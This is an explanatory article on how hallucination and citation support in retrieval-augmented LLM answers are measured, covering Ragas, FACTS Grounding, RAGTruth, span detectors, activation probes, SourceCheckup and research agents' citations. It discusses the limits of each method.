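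Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. Suppose a shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days for unopened items, and an assistant says so. If the LLM shortens this to "You can get a refund within 30 days", the checker may reject a faithful answer. The opposite error, accepting an unfaithful answer, is harder to notice. Suppose a report mentions that a company withdrew a drug and, separately, that three patients in a trial died. The sentence "The company withdrew the drug because three patients died" makes an unsupported causal claim, but it passes if the LLM splits it into "The company withdrew the drug" and "Three patients died".

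Ragas gives the LLM the user's question as well as the answer, which helps it replace words like "it" with what they refer to. The sentence-by-sentence prompt that Jacovi and colleagues tested keeps the original sentences, so the count is more stable, and it includes the whole response when the judge labels each one. It also has a separate label for greetings, opinions and other sentences that need no support. However, its results are coarser, because a sentence with four supported details and one unsupported detail fails as a whole.

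A small model can do the checking step. MiniCheck is trained to decide whether a document supports a claim, and Ragas lets developers use Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open for the same job, although an LLM still splits the answer into claims. Checking this way takes less compute, but Tamber and colleagues' tests showed that splitting text into claims does not reliably make HHEM more accurate. Jacovi and colleagues argued that specialised classifiers either handle only short texts or lack the reasoning the task requires.

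### Long answers, evasive answers and wrong documents

An answer with 19 supported claims and one wrong drug dose scores 0.95. Adding ten more supported claims raises the score to 0.97 without correcting the dose. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, deals with this by failing any response with even one unsupported claim. But that rule ignores how serious an error is and puts longer responses at a disadvantage.

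Averaging faithfulness scores over many answers can misstate the share of claims that are unsupported. Suppose one answer consists of a single unsupported claim and another contains 19 supported claims. Their average score is 0.5, even though only one of the 20 claims is unsupported. To get the share of supported claims, an evaluator should divide the total number of supported claims by the total number of claims across all answers.

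An answer can also score high while barely addressing the question. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a model is asked to summarise why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and responds, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." A report on the bad quarter would support that sentence, so it would score 1. An answer of "I don't know" contains no claims about the subject, so the formula becomes 0/0 unless the evaluator decides how to count it.

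Ragas has a separate score, answer relevance, for whether an answer addresses the question. An LLM reads the answer and writes questions that the answer might be responding to, and the score measures how similar these are to the user's question. When Es and colleagues paired normal answers with deliberately incomplete ones, the answer that annotators preferred had the higher relevance score in 78% of pairs. Developers have to look at both scores, because an evasive answer can still get a high faithfulness score.

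FACTS Grounding instead builds the penalty into its main score. LLM judges decide whether each response adequately addresses the request, and an inadequate one counts as a failure however faithful it is. In the first version, a response failed this check only if all three judges rejected it. Disqualifying these responses lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Many evasive answers probably still passed. In a test on 450 labelled responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of the inadequate ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. Since all three had to agree, the panel could have caught at most 19% of the inadequate responses, the share GPT-4o caught. Jacovi and colleagues required unanimity to filter out only the worst responses and keep the benchmark focused on faithfulness.

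None of these checks catches an answer that faithfully repeats a wrong document. Ragas originally included a context relevance score, the share of retrieved sentences that an LLM marks as useful for answering the question. It agreed with annotators 70% of the time, the lowest agreement of the three Ragas scores. Even a perfectly accurate relevance score would not flag an outdated manual on the right subject. Detecting that the manual is outdated requires evidence from outside the retrieved text, such as the web searches OpenAI's claim grader uses.

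### A rating scale in place of yes or no

Jing, Billa and Godbout (2025), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, had LLMs use a written rubric to rate how faithful a text was to its source. On four travel-industry datasets, they found that GPT-4 could accurately judge whether a generated text was consistent with its source, and explain why. They also improved entailment classifiers by training them on synthetic unfaithful texts.

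A rating scale can reflect how bad an error is. A hotel description with the wrong price can get a lower rating than one with an unsupported "charming", whereas a yes-or-no check fails both. To turn ratings into a hallucination rate, someone has to decide whether a 3 counts as hallucinated. A developer who sees a 3 also doesn't know which statement to fix unless the judge explains the rating.

In their 2023 test, Es and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10. The ratings matched the annotators' preference 72% of the time, against 95% for Ragas. The researchers broke ties at random, so part of the gap may come from pairs in which both answers got the same rating. When they asked ChatGPT directly which answer was more faithful, it matched the annotators 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Jing and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger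 model with a proper rubric can do better, but the two studies used different texts and tests, so they don't show which design is better now.

### FACTS Grounding: several judges, one verdict

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts, about half of them public. Each contains a document, a request to summarise it, rewrite it or answer a question about it, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000, and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. A model's score is the share of its responses that pass, averaged over the judges.

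The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, and all three were also on the leaderboard. Earlier research had found that LLMs tend to favour their own outputs. Jacovi and colleagues found the same here, with models rating their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. On the public half of the prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself first, while the other two judges both ranked it fourth. On the private half, it ranked itself fourth too.

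The judges' strictness made a bigger difference to the scores. On the public prompts, GPT-4o's responses passed 87% of the time with Gemini as the judge and 72% with GPT-4o itself. Strictness matters less for a ranking, because a strict judge lowers every model's score. Favouritism towards one developer's models would distort the ranking, and this is a natural worry when Google's models take the top three places on Google's own benchmark. The published scores give some reassurance, because Google's lead did not depend on Google's judge. Before disqualifications, the three Gemini models led the other six by an average of 10 points with Gemini as the judge, 12 with Claude and 15 with GPT-4o.

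In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues introduced a second version with the same prompts but only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, and the two judges came second and third with just under 70% each. The judges no longer included an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 62.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored only 50.0%, even though one of the judges was also from OpenAI. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the data-science platform Kaggle now runs the tests and holds the private prompts. Google owns Kaggle, so this does more to prevent leaks than to make the tests independent.

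The new judges still make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 human-labelled responses, and the results imply the following rates.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 73% |

These errors limit how high a model can score. If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, they would wrongly fail 17% and 27% of the responses from a model that never hallucinated, so it would score only about 78%. In late March 2026, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed GPT-5.2 as the leader with 76.17%. The 78% is a rough estimate from a small sample, but if it is about right, most of GPT-5.2's apparent 24% failure rate came from the judges' false alarms, and better models would have very little room to show an improvement.

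## RAGTruth: marking the unsupported words

Ragas rewrites an answer as a list of claims before checking it, so its score depends partly on the rewriting. Annotators can avoid that step by marking the unsupported stretches of words, called spans, in the original answer. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark spans in nearly 18,000 responses. Developers have since used the collection to train and test detectors that work word by word.

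### What the annotators marked

Six models wrote the responses: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. Each model received the same 2,965 prompts, which covered three tasks:

- answering 989 questions about daily life from three retrieved passages each
- writing overviews of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses from a structured record (parking, Wi-Fi, reservations and so on) and up to three customer reviews, a task known as data-to-text writing
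- summarising 943 news articles

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields. They saw the source text with all six responses, marked the unsupported spans and assigned each span one of four types. The examples below are shortened from Niu and colleagues' own.

| Type | Source text | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The restaurant takes no reservations. | The restaurant takes reservations. |
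| Subtle conflict | The restaurant is always crowded. | The restaurant is in a crowded area. |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout. | The restaurant offers takeout and delivery. |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions. | Stir in cooked onions. |

Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions. "Evident" and "subtle" mostly describe how easy an error is to spot, unlike clinical severity labels, which grade the harm it could do. The distinction between "evident" and "subtle" is imprecise. In one example labeled "subtle", a model made up a happy hour "from 4 pm to 7 pm" for a restaurant whose reviewer had given no times.

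Two annotators labelled each response independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses but only 78.8% on spans, and a third review settled considerable differences. The final collection has 14,289 marked spans in 7,664 of the 17,790 responses (43%).

Niu and colleagues counted true but unsupported details as hallucinations. They labeled the 1,928 spans (13.5%) that may be true, so that people who care only about false statements can exclude them. They used another label for 1,642 spans in which a model treated an empty field as a "no", for example by writing that a bar has no Wi-Fi when the Wi-Fi field in its record is blank.

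### Rates by task and by model

The table shows the share of responses with at least one span, calculated from Niu and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Questions | Business overviews | News summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 26% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 5% | 28% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32% | 84% | 22% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 95% | 31% | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 86% | 46% | 62% |
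| Mistral 7B | 38% | 93% | 65% | 66% |
| All models | 29% | 69% | 30% | 43% |

Hallucination rates varied more by model than by task, with 52 percentage points between the best and worst models and 40 between the easiest and hardest tasks. But most of the difference between models is the gap between OpenAI's two and the other four. The overall rates of those four span only 19 points, while their combined rate rises from about 41% on questions and summaries to 89% on business overviews. A developer choosing between models of similar quality would therefore learn more from testing them on the intended task than from any overall ranking.

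The rule about empty fields hides a difference between OpenAI's models. GPT-4 had 354 spans in its business overviews, 209 of which came from reading an empty field as a "no". Without those, GPT-4 would have 145 spans, compared with 315 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, calculated that spans cover about 4% of the words in both the answers and the business overviews of RAGTruth's test set. Measured by share of words, the two tasks are equally prone to hallucination, although an overview is more than twice as likely as an answer to contain a span.

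Length matters here, as it did on Vectara's leaderboard. News summaries averaged 0.29 unsupported spans for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third. Longer responses also tended to have more spans, and in answers and news summaries the spans were more common towards the end of the response.

### How a detector learns from spans

Niu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B to read a source text and a response and write out the unsupported spans. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, used a much smaller model that classifies each token instead:

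1. The program joins the source text, the question and the answer into one input of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. The model reads the whole input and gives each token in the answer a probability of being hallucinated. During training, the correct value is 1 for tokens inside a human-marked span and 0 for the rest of the answer. The source text and question have no labels of their own.
3. The program joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans.

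Joining neighbouring tokens makes sense because hallucinated tokens come in runs. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), a token in RAGTruth has a 90% chance of being hallucinated if the one before it is, and a 0.6% chance otherwise.

The larger version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters and can check 30 to 60 responses per second on one graphics processor. That is fast enough for live traffic, and unlike HHEM, it marks which words may be unsupported.

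### Scoring one sentence

To score a detector, researchers compare the characters it marked with the characters the annotators marked. Precision is the share of the detector's characters that the annotators also marked. Recall is the share of the annotators' characters that the detector found, so it is sensitivity measured in characters. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

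Kovács and Recski give an example from RAGTruth in which a model explains quartiles. The source text says the third quartile splits off the lowest 75% of the data, or the highest 25%. The model wrote that this quartile "splits the highest 75% of the data", and the annotators marked the 11 characters "highest 75%". The table shows how four possible detector outputs would score.

| Detector marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
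|---|---|---|---|
| "highest 75%" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "highest" | 100% | 64% | 78% |
| "the highest 75% of the data" | 41% | 100% | 58% |
| "75%" | 100% | 27% | 43% |

All four outputs would lead a reader to the error. The human boundary is not the only reasonable one. An annotator could defend marking "highest" or "75%" alone, because changing either "highest" to "lowest" or "75%" to "25%" would correct the sentence.

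Overlap scoring gives partial credit for these near misses, while exact matching would give the last three none. But small boundary errors can still sharply lower the score on short spans, and half of RAGTruth's spans are five tokens or shorter. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, note that a boundary error of one token can cut F1 from 100% to 20%. Counting characters also gives long spans more weight, so an invented paragraph counts for more than many wrong doses.

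A more lenient test is whether the detector marked any part of a span that a human annotator marked. Huang and Lane found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 human-marked spans in their collection. They then had GPT-5.4 review the spans that GPT-5-mini missed entirely, and it classified 64% of them as annotator errors. People did not check these classifications, so the 64% is only a rough guide.

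### How well detectors do on RAGTruth

The table gives results reported by Niu and colleagues, Kovács and Recski, and Dong and colleagues on RAGTruth's test set of 2,700 responses. The last column is recall divided by precision, which equals the amount of text the detector marked divided by the amount people marked. A value of 1.0 means the two amounts are equal, though the detector may have marked some of the wrong words.

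| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Marked text relative to human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 18.4% | 60.9% | 28.3% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.7% | 71.1% | 42.9% | 2.3 |
| o3, prompted | 43.8% | 63.2% | 51.8% | 1.4 |
| Niu and colleagues' Llama 2 13B | 55.6% | 50.2% | 52.7% | 0.9 |
| RL4HS, 14 billion parameters | 60.5% | 56.3% | 58.3% | 0.9 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 64.9% | 54.0% | 58.9% | 0.8 |
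| SOPO, 4 billion parameters | 67.3% | 59.8% | 63.3% | 0.9 |

The best detector on RAGTruth, from October 2026, misses 40% of the text that people marked as unsupported. RL4HS and SOPO both use reinforcement learning, with rewards based on how well the detector's spans overlap the human-marked ones. In SOPO's training, a larger model gives the detector hints about its mistakes without revealing the answer.

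Detectors do better at judging whether a response contains any hallucination. LettuceDetect's F1 on that task is 79.2%, and SOPO's is 84.8%. Dong and colleagues' model had already reached 84.7% before reinforcement learning, so the training mainly helped it locate errors. Ragas scored only 52.0% and missed more than half of the hallucinated responses.

The accuracy of a measured hallucination rate depends more on the balance between false alarms and misses than on F1. LettuceDetect has a precision of 80.4% and a recall of 78.1% on whole responses, so it flags about 97% as many responses as people did, and its overall rate would be nearly right. Its rate would be about 13% too low on news summaries alone and about 14% too high on answers to questions. GPT-4 Turbo flagged twice as many responses as people did.

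Some of the prompted models' apparent false alarms may be real errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators missed a substantial number of hallucinations, and that RAGTruth++, a relabelled set of 408 test examples, is much more complete. A detector trained on the original labels can learn to miss the same kinds of error and still score well, while GPT-5's score falls when it flags them.

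Niu and colleagues also used their detector to choose between responses from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Picking one at random gave a hallucination rate of 52.4%. Picking the one with fewer detected spans lowered it to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no detected spans lowered it to 19.3%, but only 328 of the 450 prompts had such a response.

### Other datasets and languages

Huang and Lane tested detectors on 6,461 examples from six human-labelled datasets, including RAGTruth, FaithBench and Mu-SHROOM. Mu-SHROOM comes from a 2025 competition, entered by 43 teams, to mark hallucinated spans in models' answers to general questions in 14 languages. The organisers found that the amount of hallucination varied between languages and that annotators often disagreed about which words to mark. The table below uses only the English part of Mu-SHROOM.

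| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Mu-SHROOM answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues' Llama 2 13B | 83.5% | 32.3% | 43.5% |
| LettuceDetect, large | 69.5% | 30.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 54.1% | 38.7% | 64.2% |

These F1 scores are averaged over responses, and a sound response with nothing marked counts as 100%. That is probably the main reason LettuceDetect scores 69.5% on RAGTruth summaries here but only 44.6% in Kovács and Recski's own test.

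The two detectors trained on RAGTruth beat GPT-5-mini on RAGTruth but lose to it on the other two datasets. Huang and Lane found that trained detectors tend to reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data. The Llama 2 detector was trained on summaries with few marked words and marked too little elsewhere. Another detector, PsiloQA, was trained on a set in which 96% of examples contained hallucinations, and it marked too much. A company that runs such a detector on its own application could therefore get a rate that reflects the training data more than the application.

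Training data in other languages is scarcer. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) describes extending LettuceDetect, which already covered seven languages, to Danish and Icelandic using hallucinated answers written by a language model. These artificial errors may be easier to spot than those models make on their own. A later competition in the Mu-SHROOM series applied span marking to models that describe images. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) reports that 27 teams took part, working in English, French, Italian and Chinese.

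### Probes that read the model's activations

All the detectors so far read the finished text. A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token as it generates text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the token is hallucinated. This takes almost no extra computation and can flag a word as soon as it appears.

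In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find made-up names, dates, citations and similar details. The models answered from memory, so the probes test factuality rather than faithfulness. Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to label the details. Its labels matched a human's on 84% of 50 sampled details. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

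The researchers dealt with the boundary problem by giving each detail the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong, so the probe only needs to give one token a high score.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Training small additions to the model along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90. This version caught 72% of hallucinated details at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones.

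Companies that use a closed model can't read its activations, but they can run its output through an open model with a probe. Obeso and colleagues found that probes worked nearly as well on other models' text. A bigger limitation is that a probe trained on individual details can miss a false relationship between two real people. The researchers also tried stopping an answer whenever the probe's score passed a threshold, but when this reduced hallucinations meaningfully, it also lost about half of the correct answers.

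### From sentences to a verdict on the whole text

Calculating a hallucination rate for whole responses requires a rule for combining the labels on each response's parts. RAGTruth and FACTS Grounding count a response as hallucinated if any part of it is. Many other datasets contain only one human label per summary, and researchers usually assume that the annotators applied the same strict rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this assumption in *Averaging Bias*.

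Five open LLM judges, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, labelled each sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). The researchers combined these labels by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum follows the strict rule, so a three-sentence summary with one error gets 0, while the mean gives it 0.67. They then checked which score correlated better with the human label for the whole summary.

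Their mathematical model explains why this comparison is informative. Suppose a summary has *M* sentences, each independently faithful with probability *p*. If the judge makes no mistakes and the annotator is strict, the minimum always equals the human label and their correlation is 1. The correlation *ρ* between the mean and the human label is lower:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{M p^{M-1}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{M-1}}$$

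With three sentences and *p* = 0.8, the correlation is 0.89. So if the mean correlates with the annotators' judgments at least as well as the minimum does, the annotators were probably not strict.

Mistakes by the judge complicate this, because one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean only slightly. Zhang and colleagues calculated that strict annotators could produce the same pattern if the judge got more than 17.5% of sentences wrong on AggreFact-CNN, or 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On the other two datasets, no error rate below 50% would be enough. Zhang and colleagues labelled the sentences of 100 summaries by hand and found that all five judges had error rates below these limits.

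| Dataset | Texts | Judges for which the mean did better | Texts people called faithful but all five judges flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The last column is the most convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on the mathematical model. The researchers reviewed a sample of 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries labeled "faithful", and 61 were unfaithful. The correlations are weaker evidence because none is above 0.47 and the model assumes that a judge's mistakes are independent of one another. On AggreFact-Other, the reviewer had to discard more than half of the sentences as fragments, which left only 28 for estimating the judges'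 error rates. Some of HaluEval's errors are website boilerplate in the original news summaries, so they may reflect how its developers assembled the dataset rather than how people rate summaries.

Asking people to label sentences instead of whole summaries may not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues had the judges check the smaller claims within each sentence on two datasets with human sentence labels. For every judge, the mean again matched the human labels better than the minimum did. People had accepted some sentences that contained an unsupported claim.

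If the stated rule is that one error makes a summary count as hallucinated, a hallucination rate calculated from whole-summary labels is therefore likely to be too low. These labels can mislead a company choosing an automated scorer, because a lenient scorer may agree with them more often than one that catches every error.

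## SourceCheckup: whether medical answers' citations support them

SourceCheckup, a program developed mainly at Stanford University, automatically checks whether the web pages cited in answers to medical questions support those answers. Someone using an assistant that searches the web sees only links after some of the sentences and has to open them to check this, whereas RAGTruth's annotators already had the source text.

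### Citation precision and citation recall

Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. An assistant that attached every page on the web to every statement would have high recall, but its precision would be very low because most of those pages would be irrelevant. Precision would be perfect in a long answer with only one citation, as long as that citation was good, but recall would be very low.

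Suppose an assistant answers a question about a sprained ankle in four sentences, with five citations (pages A to E).

| Sentence | Cited pages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest and ice reduce the swelling. | A covers only rest, B only ice | yes | 2 of 2 |
| Most mild sprains heal within a few weeks. | C gives the same time | yes | 1 of 1 |
| See a doctor if you can't put weight on the ankle. | none | no | none given |
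| Ibuprofen relieves the pain and speeds healing. | D covers only pain relief, E is about knee surgery | no | 0 of 2 |

Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. Pages A, B and D each support half of a sentence, but only A and B count. A page with partial support counts if the cited pages together support the whole sentence and no single page does alone. The advice to see a doctor may be sound, but it lowers recall because the reader cannot check it.

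These definitions, including the rule for partial support, come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). They had 34 annotators check answers from four search assistants to 1,450 queries. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%. YouChat had the lowest recall (11.1%) and precision (63.6%), yet annotators rated its answers the most useful. Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) and the lowest usefulness rating, apparently because it copied closely from its pages even when the copied text didn't address the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

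*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. An entailment model checks whether all the passages cited for a sentence together entail it. For precision, the program also tests each passage alone and then the other passages together. The model's results matched human judgements 85% of the time for recall and 78% for precision. Nine later studies reused the benchmark, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025).

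One of ALCE's experiments shows that when developers tune an application on an automated score, the score can overstate the improvement. For each question, the researchers had ChatGPT write four answers and kept the one with the highest automated recall. On one question set, automated recall rose by 8.6 percentage points, but human-judged recall rose by only 4.6.

### How SourceCheckup works

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, tested five models with SourceCheckup. The figures in this preprint predate the version that Nature Communications published in 2025. The program works in five steps:

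1. **Writing questions.** GPT-4 reads a web page and writes a question about it. The researchers used 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, UpToDate (a reference for doctors) and r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms. New questions avoid the risk that a model has memorised the answers to a published test.
2. **Collecting answers.** Each model answers in two or three sentences and gives links to its sources. One version of GPT-4 could search the web with Bing. The other four models had no search, so they had to produce web addresses from memory.
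3. **Splitting answers.** GPT-4 splits each answer into medical statements, much as Ragas does, with an instruction to keep the context in each one.
4. **Fetching pages.** The program downloads every linked page and extracts its text. It treats a link as valid if the page loads and contains text.
5. **Judging support.** GPT-4 compares every statement with every page cited in the same answer. A statement counts as supported if at least one page supports it.

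The last step ignores which sentence a link was attached to, because some models put all their links at the end. This makes it more lenient than citation recall, since a statement passes even if the page that supports it was cited for something else. But unlike citation recall, it judges pages one at a time, so the sentence about rest and ice would fail if GPT-4 left it as one statement.

### How GPT-4's verdicts compared with doctors'

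A doctor read 100 of the questions and found that all matched their pages and had an answer. GPT-4 extracted 330 statements from 72 answers. All 330 were in the original answers, and GPT-4 missed only six others.

To test the judging step, three doctors assessed 284 pairs of statements and pages. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, while two doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one person's. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors 85%, 88% and 81% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another.

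GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the models tested, but it showed no sign of favouring its own answers. On 100 pairs from Anthropic's Claude 2.1, it agreed with the doctors 89% of the time. Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that the judge had marked as unsupported, all from the version of GPT-4 with search. They agreed that 105 were unsupported, which is good evidence that the judge rarely marked a supported statement as unsupported. The researchers did not run a similar check on the statements it had marked as supported.

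### Valid links, supported statements and supported answers

The models in the table are old, but the gaps between the three columns are still instructive.

| Model | Valid links | Supported statements | Fully supported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

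Search almost eliminated broken links. Without it, the models seem to have invented most of the addresses that failed. The Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages, had copies of at most 6.5% of the failed addresses the researchers looked up for any model. But even with search, 31% of statements lacked support. Checking only whether links worked would have given the model with search a nearly perfect score. The same check would pass a legal research tool that cited a real case for a point the case does not support.

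An answer fails if even one of its statements is unsupported, and GPT-4 with search averaged about six statements per answer. If each statement independently had a 69% chance of being supported, about 11% of six-statement answers would pass.

The actual figure was 54% because unsupported statements came in clusters. More than 20% of this model's answers had no sources at all, so every statement in them counted as unsupported. If those answers were of typical length, roughly 87% of statements and 68% of answers were fully supported among the answers that did have sources. A developer would want missing sources and wrong sources reported separately because they require different fixes.

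The judge's mistakes also add up over an answer. If GPT-4 wrongly rejected 5% of supported statements, it would fail about a quarter of fully supported answers with six statements.

The type of question mattered as much as the type of model. GPT-4 with web search fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions from Mayo Clinic pages but only about 30% of those from r/AskDocs. UpToDate questions were also harder than Mayo Clinic ones. Wu and colleagues note that one page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions are open-ended and need several sources. Their method of writing questions also widens the gap, because a question based on a Mayo Clinic page has at least one authoritative page that answers it. Patients' own questions may not have one, so the Reddit figure is probably the better guide for an application that patients use.

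### What a check on support misses

A page can support a statement even if the page is wrong or applies to a different kind of patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates whether a health source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A page on adult doses could fully support a statement that misleads the parent of a small child. Wu and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether claims were true, because even medical experts can disagree about whether a claim is fully factual. They wanted readers to be able to judge the source for themselves.

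SourceCheckup also has only two verdicts, so it cannot identify partial support separately. A newer prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, adds labels for partial support, contradiction and insufficient material. Under this prompt, the judge gives separate verdicts on whether the cited page supports the claim and whether the evidence as a whole does, and must not treat a failed download as a contradiction.

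That instruction matters because many pages are hard to fetch. In Wu and colleagues' test, 3% to 7% of the valid links led to paywalled sites. If such a page loads but shows only a summary, the judge may reject a statement that the full article supports. Pages can also change between the answer and the check. A company that runs its own assistant can avoid both problems by saving the text the model received and judging against that copy.

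None of these checks can show whether the model used the page it cited. An application can write an answer from memory and then look for a page to attach. Gao and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions. The answers were almost as accurate as those written from retrieved passages, but citation recall fell from 74% to 27%. Decent answers with poor citations can therefore produce low recall. If a page found afterwards does support the answer, the answer passes the check. That is fair to the reader, but a developer learns little from it about whether the model can work from sources.

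### Search assistants and research agents in 2025 and 2026

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public search assistants and research agents. Research agents are applications that run many searches and write a long report with citations. Over half of the questions were debate questions, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the rest. GPT-5 judged whether each listed page supported each statement, and its verdicts correlated at 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 examples.

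OpenAI's research agent, running on GPT-5, had the best results. Its citation precision was 79%, and 12.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. The same model with ordinary web search had a precision of 31%, and 59% of its relevant statements were unsupported. Precision for the other four research agents ranged from 50% to 72%.

Some of the figures for unsupported statements are hard to interpret. For Perplexity's research agent, 97.5% of relevant statements were unsupported, but citation precision was 58%. Its averages imply about three accurate citations per answer, so most of those must have been attached to statements the judge classed as irrelevant to the question.

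Dead and invented links are a smaller problem, but search has not entirely solved it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems and classified a dead link as invented if the Internet Archive had no copy of the page. This can overcount invented links, because the archive misses some real pages. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question, of which 18.5% were dead and 13.3% apparently invented. For OpenAI's agent, the figures were 10.1% and 3.5%. In a separate test on expert questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% on mathematics. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed dead links in their final answers fell below 1%.

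In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 models as research agents on questions from two public benchmarks. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows five of the models, all since superseded.

| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
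|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

When Onweller and colleagues let the models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Links and relevance hardly changed. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine.

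The scoring method may explain some of the decline. It checks each cited page separately, so a sentence that combines information from two pages fails twice, and an agent that reads more pages probably writes more such sentences. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even those the citation was not meant to cover. The size of the decline is also uncertain because several of the percentages look like fractions of small counts (GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls, for example, matches 11 out of 14).

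In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, another PwC team (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the result depends on the judge. They built a report with 624 pairs of claims and citations and planted errors in many of them. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited textbook describes it as infinite. Six LLMs labelled the pairs, and a person reviewed every label and settled the disagreements. The team then compared eight LLM judges' verdicts with these labels.

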